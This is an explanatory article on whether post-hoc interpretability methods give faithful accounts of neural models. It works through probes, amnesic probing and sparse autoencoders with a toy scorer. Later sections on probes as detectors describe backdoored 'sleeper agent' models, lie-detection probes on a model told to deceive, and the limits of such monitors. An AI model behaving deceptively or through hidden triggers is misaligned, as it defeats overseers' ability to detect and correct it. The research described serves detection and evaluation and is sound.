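# Why post-hoc explanation methods fail: probes, sparse autoencoders, gradient attributions, perturbation baselines and chain-of-thought compared

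## What would make an explanation of a model faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model that someone works out after training, without changing how the model was trained. People need such explanations because engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network but not the rule the finished network follows. That rule lies in a very large number of numerical parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs come out right. Someone could read every parameter and still not know why the network rated one film review positive and another negative.

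*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) divides the study of explanations into two camps. The intrinsic camp believes that people can explain only models designed to be explainable, while the post-hoc camp believes that they can also explain ordinary, opaque models. According to the paper, the core of the dispute is how each camp ensures that its explanations are faithful, meaning true to the model's behaviour. Faithfulness matters because a convincing but false explanation gives people unfounded confidence.

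Much of the recent argument concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a hidden state, a list of numbers (activations) that summarises the token and its context, and each layer computes new hidden states from the previous ones. After the last layer, the model gives every possible output y a score called a logit. The logit is h · W_y, the sum of the numbers in the hidden state h, each multiplied by the matching weight in W_y, the list of weights for y. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, and the output with the highest logit gets the highest probability.

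*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Guide Labs, lists the tools that people commonly apply to a finished model, and five of them recur throughout the literature. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active features out of a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature matches an idea a person would recognise. Gradient attribution scores each input by how fast the logit changes when that input changes slightly. Perturbation attribution replaces an input with a baseline value and scores the input by how far the logit moves. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, which readers may take as a statement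 of its reasons.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, draw their main distinction between methods that only describe a model and methods that intervene on it. A plain probe shows what information can be decoded from the activations. It starts to provide evidence about causes when a researcher edits the direction the probe found and observes how the output changes. Barez and colleagues also note that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, so users need a way to choose among them.

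### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Current usage of both terms goes back to a 2020 article on natural language processing (NLP), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* by Jacovi and Goldberg, which argues against choosing an explanation because it makes sense. Jacovi and Goldberg do not claim to have coined either term, and they trace this sense of "faithful" to Harrington and colleagues (1985) and Ribeiro and colleagues (2016).

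An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. If a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will sound like something a person would write, but nothing ties it to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and then weighs reasons that played no part in the prediction.

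An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People do better at their task with this system because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the answers they should accept, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-supplied correct answers. A person who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

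Jacovi and Goldberg note that the definition is incomplete, because the field has no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. Researchers use tests instead, and each test rests on an assumption that usually goes unstated. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is a mistake to treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it will fail to match the model on some input. Finding such inputs can disprove the faithfulness of any method, but it shows little about whether the method is good enough for a given task or range of inputs.

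### Agreement and validity

Without an account of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues require a faithful explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model. They define faithfulness for attributions, which are sets of scores for how much each input, internal feature or concept contributed to an output. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal value, made to see how the output changes, and an intervention family is the set of interventions whose effects the scores have to predict. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, an intervention family and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions.

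1. Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions in the family to within ξ.
2. Validity: the training process supports those interventions, which means that the model either trained on the altered states or had a training objective that explicitly regularised its behaviour on them.

Agreement comes down to a subtraction. Run the model as it stands and note the logit, then apply the intervention and run the model again. The difference is the observed change. Now work out from the scores alone, without that second run, what the change ought to be. Agreement requires, for an intervention in the family, that

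|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.

The inequality comes from the report's longer, five-condition definition of a model built to be explained. The rule against using the second run excludes a circular test. If a researcher scores a word by deleting it and recording the drop in the logit, the score cannot be wrong about that deletion, so agreement tests it only on other interventions.

Validity matters because a network produces an output for any input, including out-of-distribution inputs, which resemble nothing in its training data. Its outputs on those inputs are extrapolations. A set of scores might predict the extrapolated change perfectly and still misdescribe a word's role in ordinary text, so accurate predictions cannot make up for a bad choice of intervention.

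### A scorer with two words of praise

A toy model makes it possible to check all this by hand. Picture a scorer that rates film reviews on three facts, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): x1, whether the word "excellent" is present; x2, whether the word "superb" is present; and x3, whether the review names the film's director. The scorer's hidden state has two entries, a and b, where

a = min(1, x1 + x2) and b = x3,

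and its logit for "positive" is 2a. The entry a is therefore 1 as soon as either word of praise is there, and the other word adds nothing. The entry b records the director's name, but its weight in the logit is zero. Take a review with x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, and let "removing" something mean resetting its x to 0.

| Removed from the review | Hidden state (a, b) | Logit | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
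| nothing | (1, 1) | 2 | – |
| "excellent" | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| "superb" | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| the director's name | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| "excellent" and "superb" | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

Removing one input at a time shows zero effect all three times, so it cannot distinguish a word that the scorer relies on from a name that it ignores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses essentially the same example, a small network whose output rises with its two inputs and then levels off. When both inputs are 1, resetting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The paper uses this to show that methods that perturb single inputs can underrate a feature whose contribution has saturated.

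For the review with both "excellent" and "superb", an attribution that scores each input by its single-removal drop gives the three inputs the scores (0, 0, 0). If the intervention family consists of single removals, these scores are exactly right and agreement holds even at ξ = 0. If the family also includes the joint removal of "excellent" and "superb", the natural prediction for that removal is the sum of their two scores, which is 0, but the observed drop is 2. A second attribution with the scores (1, 1, 0) predicts the joint removal perfectly but gets each single removal of a praise word wrong by 1. Whether either attribution is faithful to the model on this review therefore depends on which interventions it has to predict.

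Adding words gives yet another answer. A review with neither "excellent" nor "superb" has a logit of 0. Inserting either word raises the logit by 2, so scores of (2, 2, 0) would describe single insertions into that review. The trouble comes from what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They find that the use of heat-maps (pictures that colour each word by its score) relies on this assumption. It fails in the toy scorer because the contribution of "excellent" depends on whether "superb" is already there.

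The tolerance matters as well. At ξ = 1, the scores (1, 1, 0) meet agreement on every removal in the table, but this tolerance is lenient because it is half the range of the scorer's logit, which takes only the values 0 and 2. Even with the family fixed, the comparison depends on how the errors are combined. Over the four removals in the table, (0, 0, 0) is exactly right three times and wrong by 2 once, whereas (1, 1, 0) is exactly right twice and wrong by 1 twice. The first attribution has more exact matches, the second has the smaller largest error, and the average error is 0.5 for both.

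*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this sort of conflict as typical of the field. It breaks a measure of faithfulness into three components: which comparisons the measure makes, how it assesses each one, and how it aggregates the assessments. Measures that differ in these components can rank the same explanations differently. The Guide Labs definition leaves the comparisons (the intervention family) open and aggregates by the worst error, since one bound ξ applies to every intervention.

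### Changing the input and changing the hidden state

So far every intervention has been a change to the review. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues separate such input interventions from latent interventions, which overwrite something inside the model. In the toy scorer, a latent intervention might set a to 0 while leaving the review alone, and the logit would fall from 2 to 0. Setting b to 0 would not change the logit. The weights give attributions of 2 for a and 0 for b, and these predict the logit exactly even when someone changes both entries together, because the logit is a sum over the entries of the hidden state. The scorer therefore has exact additive scores for its hidden state, even though it has none for its words.

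Validity also has different requirements for interventions on a model's internal variables. For input interventions such as masking a token (replacing it with a special blank), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues require that the model was trained on masked contexts. For latent interventions, they require that the edit stays within the range of values observed for that variable, or uses values that training sampled. Setting a to 5 in the toy scorer yields a logit of 10, as the weights predict, but no review can produce a = 5, since the formula caps a at 1. This intervention therefore satisfies agreement but not validity. Whether a change to the words is valid depends on which reviews the scorer was trained on, which the formulas don't show.

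Latent interventions are useful because two models can produce the same outputs through different computations. Suppose a second scorer has three entries in its hidden state, x1, x2 and the product x1x2, with weights 2, 2 and −2. Its logit is 2(x1 + x2 − x1x2), which equals the first scorer's logit on every possible review, so no change to a review can distinguish the two. Jacovi and Goldberg report that many tests of faithfulness rest on the "model assumption" that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The two scorers are a counterexample if "reasoning process" means anything like the steps of the computation.

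Editing the hidden state can change the output even when deleting the corresponding word does not. In the second scorer, with both words present, setting only the entry for "excellent" to 0 changes the logit to 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, a drop of 2, although deleting the word itself leaves the logit unchanged. But no review produces the edited state, (0, 1, 1), because the product can be 1 only when both words are present. A researcher who cited the drop as evidence that the second scorer "depends on" its entry for "excellent" would be relying on a measurement of a state that does not occur.

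### How many interventions are enough?

Philosophers of causation call the redundancy in the toy scorer overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither broke the bottle. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because most of its causal methods ablate a single component (remove or overwrite it) and look for a change. Unless researchers test all combinations of components, they have no guarantee of recovering the full mechanism.

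Testing every combination is feasible only in toy cases, since three inputs allow seven different removals but thirty words allow more than a billion. Mueller recommends searching greedily through sets of components, using varied data, and intervening in both directions, by ablating a component where it is active and injecting activity where it is not. Injection may reveal a redundant cause that ablation misses, as it does for the words in the toy scorer.

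The toy scorer proves that removing one component at a time can miss what a model relies on, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real models. Mueller notes that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found a related pattern, preemption, in which a backup component takes over only when an experimenter removes the active one. When several components push toward the same output, their effects often add, so removing any one of them changes the result.

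Some researchers would rather drop scores and tolerances altogether. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes to judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The test shows an observer a model's answer to a question, once with the model's explanation and once without, and has the observer predict the model's output on a nearby variant of the question. If the explanation is faithful, it should systematically improve the predictions. This suits explanations in words, which offer no obvious way to compute a predicted change in a logit. It also avoids the objection about highlighted commas, because the observer has to predict what the model will do and gets no credit for spotting when the model is wrong. However, the principle has no counterpart to validity, and because it only compares an explanation with having none, a mostly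 wrong explanation could still pass. Like the Guide Labs definition, it depends on a chosen set of variations, here called "related inputs".

### What "no guarantee" claims

Guide Labs, which proposed the agreement-and-validity definition, stands to gain if post-hoc methods are judged unfaithful. It describes itself as "a product-focused research company" that builds interpretable AI systems, and the report that contains the definition also presents the company's own language model as the remedy. On 3 June 2026 it launched Clarity, a platform that runs on that model. *Interpretable Intelligence*, an essay on its website, has a section headed "Post hoc interpretability is reading tea leaves". None of this makes the definition wrong, and anyone can apply it without buying anything, but it is a reason to watch for claims that the company's arguments don't support. Jacovi and Goldberg, who had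 no model of this sort to promote, warned in 2020 that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that such models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

Guide Labs' report makes some claims about post-hoc methods that are stronger than its general position supports. It says that "each can in principle succeed", but that in standard practice none of them guarantees the required conditions, because nobody trained the model to support them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the web page on which the company released the report on 11 June, also says that post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. But when the report matches each method to a condition, it states without qualification that probes and sparse autoencoders violate agreement and that perturbation methods violate validity. A method lacks a guarantee if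 it goes wrong on even one model and one input, or if no step in the method rules out such a case. Showing that a particular explanation is wrong requires intervening on the model it describes and comparing the result with the explanation.

The toy scorer shows how different the two claims are. In a review that contains "excellent", lacks "superb" and names the director, removing "excellent" alone lowers the logit by 2, while removing the director's name alone leaves it unchanged. These scores correctly predict the effect of every possible removal from that review, including joint removals. On the review with both words, the same procedure applied to the same model gives only zero scores, so its prediction for removing both words is wrong by the full range of the logit.

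## Does a successful probe show that the model uses what it finds?

Madsen and colleagues conclude that probes violate agreement because a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use. Whether that conclusion is fair depends on what a probe measures.

### How a probe works

Training a probe leaves the model as it is. A researcher runs the finished model on a large set of texts, saves the hidden state h at one chosen layer, and labels each saved h with the property under study, for instance whether the main verb is in the past tense. A linear probe then computes

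ŷ = softmax(W h + c).

W holds one row of weights per label. Each label's score is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by that row, plus an offset from c. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and c, to reduce the probe's errors on the labelled examples. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on hidden states it did not train on and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, which puts one or more extra layers between h and the answer and can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses.

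High accuracy shows that the property is decodable, meaning it can be worked out from h alone. The procedure never uses the model's output, so the accuracy doesn't show what the output depends on.

A probe can succeed on information the model doesn't use. In the film-review scorer, a probe that answers "yes" whenever b, the entry for the director's name, exceeds 0.5 is 100% accurate, although the logit depends only on a, the entry for praise.

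*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes measuring this gap as the probe's accuracy above chance minus the effect of intervening, with both scaled from 0 to 1. The gap is then 1, the maximum, for b and 0 for a. The paper uses this score to frame a hypothesis about culturally specific concepts, but it has only begun to test that hypothesis.

A probe alone can't fail a test of agreement, because agreement compares predicted effects with observed ones and a probe predicts no effects. The probe on b correctly shows that b reveals whether the review names the director. The error comes when someone takes the probe's accuracy as evidence that the scorer relies on the director's name. That would imply that changing b moves the logit, and it doesn't. The Guide Labs verdict is therefore right about a common use of probes but too strong about probes themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*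 (2025), a position paper that also reports probes scoring above chance on networks with random weights, describes the error more exactly as an "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

### Control tasks

An early worry was that a successful probe might not even show that a property is present in the model, because a probe is a trained classifier and might learn the property from its own training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a fixed random tag, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's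 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is about as accurate as the linear probe on real tags, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But their selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and arbitrary tags, was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

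Other researchers doubted that random tags were the right comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag. The best probe for a control task therefore only has to memorise, so the task is a poor stand-in for a natural-language one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on the control task, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe and never from the hidden states.

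Researchers still use control tasks, and they now shape them to fit the confound they fear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another, will succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, measured in AUROC. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

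A control of this kind accounts for the probe's own contribution to its accuracy. It doesn't show whether the model uses the property, since even a perfectly selective probe on b would detect something that the scorer ignores. Voita and Titov (2020) refine probing by measuring how simple a probe can be and still extract the property, but this doesn't show use either.

### Properties that a model stores without needing them

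*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) probed models for a property that could not help with the task they were trained on. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this subset, so it gave no information about which of the three answers was correct. They also trained the same kind of model on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both models for tense and compared the results.

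For a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the tense probe reached 82.79% accuracy on the model that could not use tense and 82.93% on the comparison model, where guessing gives 50%. The two models' scores were similarly close for subject number and object number. Memorised vocabulary can't explain these scores, because the words that signal each label in the probe's training set did not appear in its test set.

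Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at a model's input) that these models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random ones in models trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy for the same architecture fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. A little tense information remained even with random initial embeddings, as the probe reached 63.07% on the model that had seen only the past tense, against 63.75% on its comparison model.

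Another experiment used an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings had the letter c inserted at random. The c had no relation to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this irrelevant information.

These were bag-of-words and recurrent models, so the figures don't show how much unneeded information a present-day language model stores. The design is also hard to apply to language models, because they learn to predict words, and tense helps with that somewhere in almost any large body of text. The experiments still show that a probe can score equally well whether or not training gave the model any reason to use the property.

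### Removing what the probe found

If a model uses a property, taking the property out of its hidden states should hurt its performance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. For a property with two values, a linear probe defines a direction w in the space of hidden states. The test subtracts from h whatever part of it lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h · w / w · w) w.

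After the subtraction, the original probe can't detect the property, but a new probe may detect it along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the altered states, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states through the rest of the model.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context and whose hidden states each contain 768 numbers. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. Any large removal makes the predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

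| Property | Probe (%) | Guessing (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 13.22 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
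| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a model contains but does not use. Probes find them easily, yet removing them made word prediction very slightly better. Removing part-of-speech information hurt prediction far more than removing random directions did. The evidence on grammatical relations is weak because removing them took out 738 of the model's 768 directions, and a model can barely work after losing that many, whichever they are.

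Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy is unrelated to importance because they found a rank correlation close to zero across the six properties. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the individual cases. Six points are very few, and raw accuracy overstates a probe's success on a property like named entities, where guessing already scores 86%. When the same six probes are ranked by how far they beat guessing, the correlation with the damage done by removing each property is about 0.77.

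The result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it can in the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as BERT's training does, accuracy before removal was about 58%. Removing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. So BERT seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries after all when it works the way it was trained to.

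### When removal takes too much or too little

Amnesic probing needs a probe that picks out the property and nothing else. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can mix in other features even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This can happen with the toy scorer. If a researcher trains the probe for the director's name only on reviews that both name the director and praise the film, or do neither, every hidden state is (1, 1) or (0, 0). A probe that reads b alone and one that reads a + b both separate these states perfectly, but each point is 0.5 from the dividing line with b and about 0.71 with a + b. A training method that prefers the widest margin will therefore choose a + b, although a adds nothing to accuracy.

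Removing the probe's direction, w = (1, 1), from the state (1, 1) gives (0, 0), and the logit drops from 2 to 0. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the scorer relies on the director's name, which does not affect its output. Removing w = (0, 1) instead would have changed the state to (1, 0) and left the logit at 2.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in practice with classifiers that did not use the property. In one experiment, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which often accompany contradictions. They trained the classifier only on examples with a single value of the property, so it did not rely on the property and removal should have changed nothing. But whenever negation and contradiction had any correlation in the data used for removal, repeated removal reduced the classifier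 to random guessing. On two sets of Twitter posts, where the properties were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. In each case, a researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier used the property.

Elazar and colleagues anticipated that removal might take correlated information with it. To check, they gave the correct labels back to the model, retrained its final part, and measured whether performance recovered. In most cases it did, but they acknowledged that the removal might still have taken unrelated properties, with the labels letting the model compensate for the loss. This can happen with the toy scorer. The director's name and the praise always occur together in the training reviews above, so an output layer that receives the label for the director's name can reproduce the original logit exactly, and the check passes even though the conclusion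 is false.

Barez and colleagues point out that redundancy can also keep performance unchanged after a property is removed, even when the model uses that property. Elazar and colleagues' procedure removes only what a linear probe can find at one layer, so a nonlinear trace of the property would survive. They suggested that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier layer.

Amnesic probing can also create states that no review can produce. For example, a review that praises the film without naming the director has the state (1, 0), and removing w = (1, 1) changes it to (0.5, −0.5). Amnesic probing thus adds a prediction about an intervention, which the probe alone lacked, but neither the procedure nor the model's training ensures that the model can handle the altered states.

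### Probing and intervening on recent models

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) applies both probes and causal interventions to the same models, which were trained on text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full hidden state was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. A weaker probe, restricted to a single direction, peaked at layer 5 but did well across the first sixteen layers, so it didn't single that layer out. In a second model, BAGEL, the property was decodable only in certain layers, and intervening along the single direction had no effect.

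*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Earlier work had shown that intervening on the probe's direction changes the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues told the model to answer deceptively about 1,600 factual statements and used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sharply the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

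Then they removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers for a set of 16 and 27% for a set of 54. Removing equally large sets of features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Nearly every response was still a clean "True" or "False", so the flips were not a sign of a broken model. The features that only the probe favoured mainly affected the probe's own reading.

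Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the output, so some advantage was to be expected, and on held-out statements it narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's direction was also causal to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show that a good probe can be irrelevant. It does show that the probe's weights don't reveal which parts of the probe matter. The flips didn't make the model more honest either. In a set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way.

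Low probe accuracy doesn't reliably show that a model ignores the information, either. Elazar and colleagues reasoned that a model can't be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance. But *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found parts of the middle layers where probes recovered little about the count, although patching those parts changed the answer. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the parts representing the objects, but patching those parts had no effect.

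Many researchers test a probe by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state and watching the output. If the output changes, something along that direction matters, but it need not be the property the probe is named after. For example, adding (1, 1) to any state of the toy scorer raises the logit by 2, but a researcher who had labelled that direction "names the director" would be wrong about the cause. Madsen and colleagues raise the same concern about directions that are useful for steering.

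### Probes as detectors

None of this counts against a probe used only to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe a simple detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well until a trigger appears, such as a date of 2024, and then to act harmfully. MacDiarmid and colleagues took questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, averaged the hidden states that followed the answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of over 99%, though the examples that defined it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

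A probe used as a detector only needs a reliable correlation, which can be tested on held-out data without intervening on the model. A smoke alarm is useful even though smoke doesn't cause fires. The same reasoning applies to privacy audits. If a company shares hidden states with others, the audit needs to establish whether someone could read a person's gender from them, and a probe tests this directly.

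This defence doesn't cover claims about what the detector's direction represents. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed their success to the large distance between triggered and ordinary hidden states, which lets many directions separate the two. A direction built from questions about danger may therefore work without representing danger. Researchers had also planted the behaviour being detected, and deception that arose in ordinary training may not stand out as clearly. A developer who deletes the direction to remove the behaviour is assuming that the direction helps cause it, and that assumption needs a causal test.

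Even if a probe only needs to correlate with deception, an AUROC of 99% may not be enough. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 99% of deceptive conversations while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 101 of every 10,000 conversations, and only about one of those will be deceptive. That may be good enough for choosing which conversations a person should read, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model honest. Barez and colleagues similarly accept probes for early detection and triage but reject them as a way to evaluate safety.

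A detector must also keep working on data unlike its training set. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell in which syntax probes failed to carry over to new kinds of text. Tiwari and colleagues cite two findings relevant to lie detection. Long and colleagues (2025) found that a model's representations of truth change when it is instructed to deceive, and Sahoo and colleagues (2026) found that highly accurate probes can pick up on the format of a task. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe fitted at one stage of a model's training also gets worse at another.

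This can happen when a correlation in the probe's training data breaks elsewhere. The toy probe that reads a + b classifies every training review correctly. But on a review that names the director without praise, or praises without naming the director, a + b is exactly 1, the dividing line. If ties count as "no", the probe gets every review of the first kind wrong and every review of the second kind right, so its accuracy over equal numbers of each is 50%. Kumar and colleagues propose measuring accuracy on only the examples where the usual correlation fails, and comparing it with that of a probe trained on data without the correlation. A probe that read b alone would score 100% on those examples. The test requires someone to have guessed which correlation to break.

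## Are sparse autoencoder features the units a model computes with?

A probe needs labels, so it can find only what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. Researchers train it on a model's hidden states, then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this method has found striking features, such as ones that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to emotional states.

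Some researchers hoped that an SAE could list every feature a model uses, so that someone could check the list for safety properties, such as that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope assumes that there is a single objective way to divide a network into features and that SAEs can find it.

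### Superposition and the training objective

The idea behind SAEs is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features than its hidden state has entries. This is possible if each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states and only a few features are active at a time, so that directions that are nearly perpendicular rarely interfere with each other. It would explain why a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. In symbols, a hidden state h is a sum

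h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ,

where the f's are the directions of the true features, m is much larger than the number of entries in h, and most of the a's are zero.

An SAE tries to recover this sum from the hidden states alone. In the standard form, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an encoder computes the feature activations z and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

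z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most activations to zero. Column j of W_dec is the direction d_j of feature j, so ĥ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

averaged over many hidden states. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term penalises total activation, and λ sets the balance between them. Training usually also fixes the length of every d_j at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

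Newer SAEs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK does the same across a batch of hidden states, and JumpReLU zeroes any activation below a learned threshold.

This loss does not include the model's output. Suppose a second film-review scorer computed the same hidden state (a, b), where a records praise and b records the director's name, but its logit were 2b instead of 2a. It would rate reviews by whether they name the director, yet an SAE trained on it would be identical to one trained on the original scorer. SAE training therefore cannot show which entry determines the score.

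### The sparsest account of the toy scorer

Suppose someone trains an SAE on the reviews that misled the probe, where praise and the director's name always occur together and every hidden state is (1, 1) or (0, 0). One dictionary has separate features for praise, with direction (1, 0), and the director, with direction (0, 1). Another has a single merged feature with direction (0.71, 0.71). Both can rebuild (1, 1) exactly, but the separate features need two activations of 1, a total of 2, while the merged feature needs one activation of 1.41. The merged dictionary therefore has the lower loss. The penalty also shrinks each activation by λ/2, but the separate features never have a lower loss for any λ. The merged dictionary also has the lower loss if the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their activations, because it uses one feature instead of two.

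The problem appears when we apply an encoder to reviews that have only one of the two properties. The encoder measures how far each hidden state extends along the merged direction. The error, h − ĥ, is the part of the hidden state that the SAE does not reconstruct. The logit is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it splits exactly into contributions from the feature and the error.

| Review | Hidden state | Activation | Rebuilt state | Logit from the feature | Logit from the error | Actual logit |
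|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and director | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Praise only | (1, 0) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Director only | (0, 1) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

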